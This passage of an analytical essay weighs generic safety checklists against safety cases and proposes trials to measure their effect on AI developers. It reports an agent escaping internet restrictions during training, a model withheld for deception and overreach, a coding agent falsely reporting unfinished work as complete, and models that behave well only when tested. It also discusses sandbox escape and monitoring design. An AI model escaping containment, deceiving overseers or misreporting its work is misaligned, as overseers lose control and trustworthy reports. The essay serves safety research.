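The companies' later changes were mostly narrower than anything on the UK list. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI paused some work, isolated test systems from networks more strictly, and set up monitoring that should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds that the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of their own test environments. Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability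 and privacy work. They must have left other work undone, and whether the move was a net gain for safety depends on whether that was product work or other safety work.

OpenAI made its first changes by 18 August, but the problem continued. In September an agent in a training run got through a gap in the internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, according to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. That month Fried and Sabin (2026) also reported, in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, that the company was introducing a new process for staff to report safety issues internally. Better reporting should raise the number of known incidents for a while even if the true number is falling, so simply comparing counts from before and after these changes would be almost useless.

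The most encouraging evidence comes from tests built on real failures. After a different model misbehaved in internal use, OpenAI withdrew it and turned the observed failures into new tests. OpenAI says that versions that did better on these tests also behaved more safely when staff used them. The expert surveys lack this link between test results and outcomes. However, this is the company's own account of its model, and it changed other safeguards at the same time.

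Testing before release has also changed at least one decision. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to go beyond what users had asked for. The cancellation is better evidence of testing's effect than a completed form would be, but it doesn't show how much harm was prevented. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also gave a commercial reason, saying that users wouldn't have liked the model.

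### The case for a common list

Generic lists are easiest to defend as a minimum for weaker developers. Four of the nine companies in the index have no framework, and a company that has never considered how people could misuse its model may gain a good deal from a list that prompts it to do so. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers in this position, starts with preliminary tests that need few resources and adds more demanding ones if a model turns out to be capable.

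The hospital evidence modestly supports this defence, because the surgical checklist seemed to help more in poorer countries. But the childbirth trial in India shows that better practice doesn't always save lives. An AI company with nobody who can interpret a test for dangerous abilities might run the test, file the result and release the model anyway. A template also makes it easy for a company to fill in the placeholders and publish a policy without thinking about it.

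A common list also helps lawmakers and auditors. An auditor can't check a company against standards that each company invents for itself, and the Carnegie Endowment argues that voluntary commitments let developers and governments try out rules before anyone enforces them. Some of this has happened. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework explaining how its practices meet California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. In September, Lehane (2026) wrote on the company's behalf, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, that it wanted mandatory national requirements. So its voluntary framework hasn't stopped OpenAI from asking for regulation, although experiments suggest that voluntary action can weaken other people's support for strict rules. Supporting regulation in general is also easier than supporting a particular bill, and the index's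 reviewers thought OpenAI's positions on legislation didn't match its public statements on safety.

Current frameworks would be hard to audit. The Future of Life Institute reports that they rarely set numerical thresholds and often don't make clear who has the authority to stop a release. An auditor can confirm that a company held a review, but not that the company "sufficiently minimized" a risk, in OpenAI's wording, unless someone has defined what counts as sufficient.

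OpenAI has since proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross an agreed level of ability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from 1 December. The levels would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, along with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture the improvement that comes from letting a model reason step by step. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. If the levels depended on such a measure, a company's model could be rated below a level when its actual ability was well above it.

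Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November that much of the testing still happened inside the firms that build the models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Whether the body provides outside scrutiny will depend on who runs it and whether it can overrule its founders.

### Safety cases

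The main alternative to a list is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have used safety cases, but the debate about using them for frontier AI has only just begun. The main claims in their favor in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) are that writing out the whole argument helps a company and its critics find the holes in it, and that the company can choose whatever methods suit the system.

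Suppose a company wants to test a model in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from outside systems. The sandbox fails in 1 of every 1,000 runs, and the monitoring misses 1 in 10 escapes. If the two failures are independent, an escape goes unnoticed in 1 of every 10,000 runs. If one configuration error can disable both, the monitoring could miss every escape, and the rate could rise to 1 in 1,000. A checklist with one box for the sandbox and another for monitoring would look the same either way. A safety case would require the company to argue that the two failures are independent, and a reviewer could then look for a shared weakness.

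The company might support the figure for the sandbox by trying to break out of it. If 3,000 attempts all failed, the company could be about 95% confident that attempts of that kind succeed less than once in 1,000. The test would show little about whether a more capable model could escape in a new way, and the company would have to acknowledge this limit in a good safety case.

OpenAI adopted the idea after the summer's incidents. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI describes full safety cases as a goal and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models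 safer* lists the main safeguards. Developers would attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, keep records that a model can't alter, monitor training as it happens, and stop rewarding models that cheat on their tasks. The guidelines don't cover the use of a finished model.

卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes a review process in which another member of staff would write a dissent report, looking for flaws in the safety case and estimating the risk separately, and the training team would have to reply. Senior leaders would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. If nobody answered a priority alert in time, training would stop automatically. This process is stricter than OpenAI's 2025 framework, which allowed the company's leadership to reject its safety group's advice.

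A team probably couldn't satisfy a hostile colleague by ticking boxes. But the arrangement depends on people feeling free to object, and the reviewers all work for the company that wants the model finished. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead its safety-case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that the three had broken rules on handling sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Outsiders can't settle who is right, but either way, a dissent report will be less useful if its author worries about how managers will take it.

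Safety cases can also go wrong in the same ways as lists. Much of OpenAI's proposal is a list of good practices. A team in a hurry could copy last year's argument and change the model's name. Anthropic says a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages, and it has published only sketches of some. A document that long may go unread, like the method statements on Australian building sites.

The danger of displacement may be even greater with a safety case than with a checklist, because the people writing it have to understand the risks. If five safety researchers spend four 40-hour weeks on a case, that takes 800 hours from people who would otherwise be attacking the sandbox or reading the alerts. This could still be a good use of their time, especially if they learn where to attack by writing the case. An ordinary programmer could fill in a form in half an hour, but would probably find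 fewer problems.

In its November post, OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases, and that its new requirements slow releases but make it more confident. That confidence doesn't measure whether the requirements reduce incidents. The company also rebuilt its sandboxes, extended its monitoring and cut off internet access within the same few months, so even a sharp fall in incidents wouldn't show that the safety cases had helped.

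## How the effects on AI developers could be measured

A randomised trial could separate the effect of one safety measure from the effects of other changes an AI company makes at the same time. Nobody has carried out the trial proposed here, and its results are invented, but the sample sizes come from standard formulas and researchers have used parts of the design elsewhere.

### The list, the teams and the comparison

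The trial would test a one-page generic checklist with about 20 questions on data, access, testing, monitoring and release. Randomly chosen teams would have to complete it before each evaluation, when a company tests what a model can do and how it behaves. The other teams would work as usual and receive the checklist at the end if it worked.

Researchers should randomly assign whole teams, not individuals, because colleagues share documents and would soon pass the checklist on to each other. Teams without the checklist should have as many meetings with the researchers as teams with it, so that any change in behavior caused by being studied (the Hawthorne effect) is the same in both groups. Berman and colleagues warn that pressure from managers or unusually keen participants can make a tool seem successful.

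They also recommend that evaluators write down a "theory of change", a chain of causal statements about how a tool is supposed to work, and test each link if they can. For one question on the checklist, the chain might run like this:

1. Staff read the question about network access before they test a model.
2. The question prompts someone to look at the actual settings.
3. That person recognises a wrong setting and has the authority to fix it.
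4. Fewer models therefore reach systems outside the test.

In the Indian childbirth trial, staff carried out more of the steps but no fewer babies died, and researchers still disagree about which later link failed. If the AI trial recorded all four links, researchers could explain a disappointing result. They should also publish their main outcome and method of analysis before the first team starts, so that nobody can pick the best-looking result afterwards.

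### Faults planted in test set-ups

Serious incidents are too rare to be the main outcome of a trial this size. Seeded faults, like the simulated phishing emails in San Diego, solve this problem because researchers decide how many there are. An evaluation set-up is a good place for them because its sandbox, model permissions, monitoring and scoring method can each be wrong. Researchers could leave a gap in the internet restrictions, send alerts to a mailbox nobody reads, or put a working password in a file the model can open. These faults would be plausible, since several of the 2026 incidents began in test set-ups.

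A few people outside the teams would record every planted fault and remove it before any model ran in the environment. The main outcome would be the share of faults that each team caught in its own review. Some set-ups should contain no planted fault, because a team that rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. About half the faults should concern matters the checklist doesn't mention. If a trial planted only listed faults, the checklist would look successful even when staff had become better at finding those but worse at finding others.

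Suppose teams catch 40% of the faults without the list, and the company wants to be able to detect a rise to 60%. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold, the number of reviews needed in each group is

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two catch rates. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², in which 1.96 corresponds to the 5% threshold in a two-sided test and 0.84 to the 80% chance. With one planted fault per review, this gives

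*n* = 7.84 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.2² = 94.1, or 95 reviews per group.

A sample of 95 reviews per group would be enough if every review came from a different team. Reviews by the same team resemble each other, because some teams are better at this than others, so ten reviews from one team contain less information than ten from ten teams. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of reviews per team and *r* is the correlation between reviews within a team. With ten reviews per team and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The trial would then need 95 × 1.9 = 180.5, or 181 reviews per group, which would take 19 teams per group.

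Nobody knows the true correlation for AI teams, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Correlation within a team | Multiplier | Reviews per group | Teams per group, at ten reviews each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 95 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 138 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 1.90 | 181 | 19 |
| 0.3 | 3.70 | 352 | 36 |

A small pilot could estimate the correlation before the company commits itself. The formula also slightly underestimates the sample needed when there are few teams, so it would be wise to add one or two teams to each group. Smaller benefits are much harder to detect. A rise from 40% to 50% would need 385 reviews per group before the correction and 732 after it, or 74 teams.

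Real incidents need far larger samples. If 2% of projects have a serious incident and the checklist halves that to 1%, the calculation is

*n* = 7.84 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) ÷ 0.01² = 2,312.8, or 2,313 projects per group,

before any allowance for projects that share a team. No AI developer is likely to have that many comparable projects. Ordinary software firms together do, and some already keep the necessary records. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes a panel run by the software vendor Faros that covers 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams and tracks bugs and incidents. If each team contributed five projects, with a correlation of 0.05, a trial would need about 556 teams per group. But most of the incidents it counted would presumably be faults such as a crashed payment page, so it would say little about models escaping from sandboxes.

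### Measuring displacement

To measure what the checklist displaces, the researchers would have to name the more valuable measures before the trial starts. Otherwise they could search afterwards for any activity that happened to decline. They might name permission reviews, checks that alerts reach someone on duty, and attack tests, in which a colleague spends a few hours trying to get out of the sandbox. Teams would log the hours they spent on each measure and whether they completed it. Hours alone would not be enough, because a team that spends fewer hours on attack tests may have stopped doing them properly or may just have become quicker.

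The logs would also show what share of the time spent on the checklist is taken from better safety work, which is the hardest number in the net-effect formula to measure. If the checklist takes an hour per evaluation, and teams that use it spend 0.6 fewer hours per evaluation on the named measures than teams that don't, the share is 60%.

The researchers would also need to know what each measure is worth. They could randomly assign teams to four groups, with these invented results:

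| Group | What the team must do before each evaluation | Seeded faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Its usual preparation | 40% |
| Checklist | Complete the checklist | 50% |
| Attack test | Run the attack test | 75% |
| Both | Complete the checklist and run the attack test | 80% |

Ten teams in each of the four groups would be enough to detect a 20-point effect of either measure, because the 20 teams with the checklist can be compared with the 20 without it, and likewise for the attack test. This comparison works only if the checklist adds about as much with the attack test as without it. Testing whether one measure changes the effect of the other would take roughly four times as many teams to detect a change of the same size.

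In these results the checklist looks worthwhile, since it raises the catch rate by 10 points on its own and by 5 points alongside the attack test. But this design can't show whether the checklist displaces the attack test, because teams in the "both" group have to run the test however long the checklist takes. In an ordinary company, nobody enforces this, so a team could cut back on the test to make time for the checklist.

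The trial therefore needs two more groups, whose teams decide for themselves how to spend their usual safety time. All of them may run the attack test and none of them has to, but one group must complete the checklist. Suppose that teams without the checklist choose to run the attack test for 60% of evaluations, and teams with it for only 30%. If the evaluations they choose are typical, the catch rates will be:

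- Without the checklist: 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 40% = 61%
- With the checklist: 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 50% = 59%

The checklist would then do slightly more harm than good, even though it improved results in both comparisons where the company set what teams did. Detecting this two-point loss directly would take about 9,400 reviews per group, too many for the trial. But the trial could easily detect the cause, a fall from 60% to 30% in the use of attack tests. That takes only 40 evaluations per group, or 8 teams after the same correction for similarity within teams. Teams probably form habits about what they run, so the correlation within teams may be nearer 0.5, which would raise the requirement to 22 teams per group.

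A company that can run only part of this study should run the two free-choice groups. They show what happens when an organisation adopts the checklist in the usual way, while the other four groups mainly help to explain the result. If some teams ignored the checklist, researchers could add a complier estimate, as in the childbirth trials, but the main result should count every team assigned to it.

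### Asking safety staff to divide a budget

A cheaper experiment could test for displacement in people's decisions, much as the carbon-tax experiments did with voters. People who work on safety at AI companies would each read about a model that is nearly ready for testing and divide 100 hours among several safety measures. A random third would read nothing more. Another third would also read that the team had already completed a generic checklist, without using any of the 100 hours. The rest would have to spend 20 of the 100 hours on the checklist.

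Suppose that participants who hear nothing about a checklist allocate 50 hours to attack tests on average, those who hear that the team has completed one allocate 42, and those who have to spend their own time completing it allocate 35. The drop of 8 hours must come from reassurance, because the completed checklist took none of the participants' time. The further drop of 7 hours reflects the time the form takes. A shorter checklist would reduce the loss of time, while a frank statement of what the checklist leaves out might reduce the false reassurance. The checklist in the experiment must not cover the danger that the attack tests address, because otherwise the reassurance wouldn't be false.

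If answers had a standard deviation of 20 hours, the experiment would need 98 people in each of its three groups, or 294 in total, to detect a difference of 8 hours. They would probably have to come from several companies. People may also be more thoughtful about imaginary hours than about real ones. To give the answers real consequences, companies could agree to carry out one in twenty of the participants' plans on real projects.

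### Randomising tasks or the order of adoption

METR showed in 2025 that a randomised trial can be run on busy engineers doing their normal work, although it was testing AI tools and not a safety measure. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. The researchers then randomly assigned each task, with equal odds, to allow or forbid the use of AI. Listing the tasks first stopped the programmers from redefining a task to suit the tools they were allowed.

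Tasks took the programmers 19% longer with AI, but they had expected to be 24% faster and still believed after the study that they had been 20% faster. That is a good reason not to judge a safety checklist by asking teams whether it helps. The researchers also collected screen recordings and labelled 143 hours of them in detail to see how people spent their time. Similar recordings in a checklist trial could show whether someone who ticked "network access checked" had opened the network settings, although staff might reasonably object to this much surveillance.

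A company could randomly require each team to use the checklist for some evaluations and not for others. Comparing each team's work with and without the checklist would keep differences between good and bad teams from skewing the result. However, people who remember the checklist's questions will do better on evaluations without it too, so the trial will understate the benefit. Such trials are therefore better suited to studying how much time a checklist takes than what people learn from it.

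METR's attempt to repeat the trial shows how such a study can go wrong. METR (2026) had data on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks by February 2026 but considered the results unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One didn't finish any task where AI was forbidden. A participant in the earlier trial admitted something similar in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, explaining that he didn't want to risk losing AI on tasks that felt important or daunting. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

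In a checklist trial, teams might hold back their most urgent evaluations in case they had to fill in a form. The company could prevent this by using its project records to enter every evaluation in the trial automatically. METR also suggests giving everyone fixed tasks, and set-ups with seeded faults would qualify. Time logs are harder to fix, because some developers in METR's study worked on something else while an AI agent did the task and couldn't say how long the task had taken. Teams that run several agents at once would have the same difficulty logging the hours they spend on safety.

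A company that has already decided to adopt a checklist everywhere could still test it by having teams adopt it in random order, in what is called a stepped-wedge trial. For example, 24 teams could work without the list for two months, and then six teams could adopt it every two months until all had it. For six of the ten months, teams with the list could be compared with teams still waiting. This comparison is especially useful in AI, because a new model or a public scandal halfway through would affect both groups at once. But waiting teams may start following the list early, as the English intensive care units seem to have done with the steps against infection, and the comparison would end once the last teams adopted the list.

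### Experiments on coding agents

Programmers increasingly hand work to coding agents, AI systems that read, write and test software largely by themselves. Many projects include a file of standing instructions for these agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of such files, found at least one rule in 98.2% of them. About half the projects told the agent to verify its work before saying it was finished, an instruction that would fit on almost any safety checklist. Researchers can randomise these instructions across hundreds of runs in a few days, and have begun to.

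*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested a 278-word file of generic rules on topics such as passwords, payments and handling invalid input. Four agents worked on up to 20 small software projects with the file, with no file, or with a neutral text of about the same length. Dhuri published the hypotheses and analysis code before the experiment and marked the work with tests the agents couldn't see.

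Dhuri found no bugs of the kinds the study looked for, with or without the file, so the rules had none to prevent. The finished software passed 98.2% of the hidden tests without the file and 90.9% with it. Nearly all of the fall came from one agent, OpenAI's Codex CLI, whose pass rate dropped from 99.0% to 67.7%. Under one rule, programs had to require an identifying key before acting on certain requests, so that a repeated request wouldn't take effect twice. Codex CLI applied this rule to parts of the software where the task hadn't called for it, and the hidden tests failed because they never sent a key. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex CLI reported that the work was complete when it had passed fewer than half of the hidden tests.

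Codex CLI passed every test with the neutral text, so the trouble came from what the rules said rather than from having an extra page. But one researcher wrote the rules, built the projects and did all the marking, and each combination ran only once. The 11 mistaken reports also came from only four projects, because later steps inherited earlier errors. Excluding Codex CLI, the average fall was 1.3 points, which chance could explain.

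A generic rule can therefore do harm when a reader applies it where it doesn't belong. The study can't show whether such rules are useful, because there was nothing for them to prevent. Dhuri had adapted the file from a 267-word specification. *Specification Before Generation* (2026) reports that this specification reduced the targeted defects for all five models that used it to write code in a single attempt. It helped most where the models were weakest, just as the surgical checklist seemed to help most in poorer countries.

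Two other studies used real software projects. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 138 tasks from projects whose developers had written instruction files. Success rose by an average of 2.4 percentage points with those files, a difference that chance could explain. The agents generally followed the instructions, so, as in the childbirth trial, compliance rose but the main outcome hardly changed. When a file mentioned a particular installation tool, the agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and searched more of the code.

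The extra work also raised the average cost of a task by 20% or more when language models wrote the instruction files, with no gain in success. At a 20% increase, a budget for 100 tasks covers only about 83. If those tasks were safety tests, the instruction file would have displaced about 17 of them.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, likewise found no measurable effect on success in 288 runs by two agents. The near misses Khatri examined came mostly from a lack of skill, such as choosing the wrong approach, which more information about the project would not have fixed. But with only 17 tasks, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Khatri estimates that detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks, and says that repeating the same tasks barely helps, which is the same problem as with ten reviews by the same team. In Khatri's own simulation,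 however, repeats helped considerably. Going from three to ten raised the chance of detecting a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%, which is still below the usual 80%.

The same approach would suit seeded faults. Agents could review evaluation set-ups with a generic checklist, with an instruction to look for ways out of the sandbox, with both, with neither, or with a neutral text. Using 95 different set-ups in each of the five groups would take 475 runs. These would cost a little over $600 in total at about $1.30 a run, which is roughly what one of Gloaguen and colleagues' agents cost on typical tasks. Capping each agent's spending would also test displacement, because it would show whether agents skip the search for ways out when they have to work through the checklist. The set-ups should be hard enough that agents miss some faults. Researchers would have to check this for each agent separately,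 since six of the 15 shared tasks in Khatri's study were borderline for exactly one of the two agents.

In experiments on AI agents, an agent begins each run with no memory of the last, so the checklist can't affect the comparison group, and the logs record everything the agent did. People remember the checklist, get bored, worry about blame and compete for a manager's attention. Agents followed their instruction files quite faithfully, while hospital staff in San Diego often closed the phishing page at once. Agent experiments will therefore tend to exaggerate how well people would comply, and they can't measure whether a completed form reassures an executive.

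They should be better at showing whether a question helps a willing reader find a fault, and whether two rules conflict. A company could use them to discard bad items before asking its staff to try the rest. Where agents prepare the evaluations themselves, the results apply directly, because the instruction file is the checklist.

### New laws as natural experiments

Several US states are imposing similar duties on AI developers, which might seem to allow a comparison without a trial. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, it covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its strictest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and regularly send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from their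 internal use of their models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that Illinois's SB 315 also starts at the beginning of 2027 and adds independent audits, while California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York.

Researchers often study a law by comparing places that adopt it at different times, which works when each place has its own firms or patients, as Ontario had its own hospitals. But the same few AI companies operate in all three states. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, wherever the company has its headquarters. A developer can hardly follow one safety framework in Chicago and another in San Francisco, so there will be no unaffected group to compare. New York's and Illinois's laws also take effect together, which makes it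 nearly impossible to separate the effect of the audits from that of the faster reporting. Both start just after the companies changed their safeguards in response to the 2026 incidents, so the effects of those changes will also be hard to separate from the effects of the laws.

Incident reports won't settle the matter either. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), New York's 72-hour reporting deadline starts when a company concludes that an incident has happened or learns facts that make this reasonable to believe, so a company with poor monitoring will report fewer incidents. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) adds that the reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, and that a loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury.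 The figures might therefore omit many escapes from sandboxes. Even with complete reports, the numbers would be very small. If incidents fell from ten one year to five the next, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time.

Researchers could also compare developers with revenue just above the $500 million threshold to those just below it. This kind of comparison needs dozens of companies close to the threshold, and there are probably only a few.

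Comparing teams within the same company would be more useful, since some work on models above the computing threshold, which the law covers, and others on smaller ones. Suppose that attack testing falls from 40 to 30 hours a month in the covered teams and from 38 to 36 in the others. The covered teams' testing has then fallen by 8 hours a month more than the others', (30 − 40) − (36 − 38) = −8, which might be time lost to the new paperwork. The gap might also have another cause, since the largest models attract the most attention after a scandal. But this comparison would address displacement directly, and it needs only time logs. Companies would have to start keeping them before January, because nobody can reliably reconstruct the earlier hours afterwards.

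New York could also run a better experiment than the one its law provides. The state has set up a centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems and help review companies' safety frameworks. If the centre can't review everything at once, it could choose the order at random and compare how well teams catch seeded faults before and after their review. There are so few companies that it would have to randomise teams or products instead.

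### Few companies, secrecy and rare harms

The trial randomises teams, so the small number of frontier developers is a less serious obstacle than it would be if the trial randomised companies. Four companies with ten suitable teams each could fill the four assigned groups. The trial should randomise teams separately within each company, so that a generally careful company's teams don't end up mostly in one group. Similar results across the four companies would be good evidence about those companies, but weaker evidence about a small start-up where one person does all the safety work.

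Companies will not want outsiders to see their security arrangements, and they don't have to reveal them. An outside body could hold the random assignments and the record of planted faults, and publish only how many faults each group caught and how many hours it spent. The greater danger is that a company withholds a bad result, so companies should agree to publication before anyone knows the outcome. The report should include the number of teams that dropped out of each group.

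Some people will try to make the numbers look good. Managers who chose the checklist may give extra help to the teams that use it, and teams may learn from friends which faults to expect. Researchers can replace the faults regularly, keep them secret from whoever writes the checklist, and have the reviews marked by people who don't know which teams used it. They can also check a sample of the time logs against computer records. These precautions won't stop every attempt, but staff will have less reason to cheat if the company promises not to use the results in performance reviews.

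If the list spreads to teams that aren't supposed to have it, the trial will underestimate its effect. Suppose a third of the comparison teams get the list and benefit as much as the teams assigned to use it. A true difference of 20 points would shrink to about 13, and the trial would need (20 ÷ 13.3)² = 2.25 times as many reviews to detect it. Assigning teams that share staff as a single unit reduces this spread but leaves fewer units to randomise. The researchers should at least ask every team which lists it used.

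The hardest objection to answer is that the harms people most fear from AI may never occur during a trial. If a project had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe and a checklist halved it, a trial would need about 4.7 million projects per group to detect the benefit. Nobody could run a trial that large, and its result would depend on waiting for catastrophes to happen. Researchers have to rely instead on events that could lead to a catastrophe, such as faults that teams miss, alerts that nobody answers and models that get out of a sandbox without doing damage.

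These substitutes can mislead. Intensive care units in Brazil used fewer central lines and gentler ventilator settings, but their patients died about as often as before. A team could likewise become very good at finding gaps in internet restrictions while its real danger was a model that behaved well only when tested. Researchers can partly check for this by recording real near misses in every team for a year or two after the trial. If the teams that caught the most seeded faults have as many near misses as the rest, and monitor their models equally closely, the researchers planted the wrong faults. They should then base the next set on what actually went wrong.
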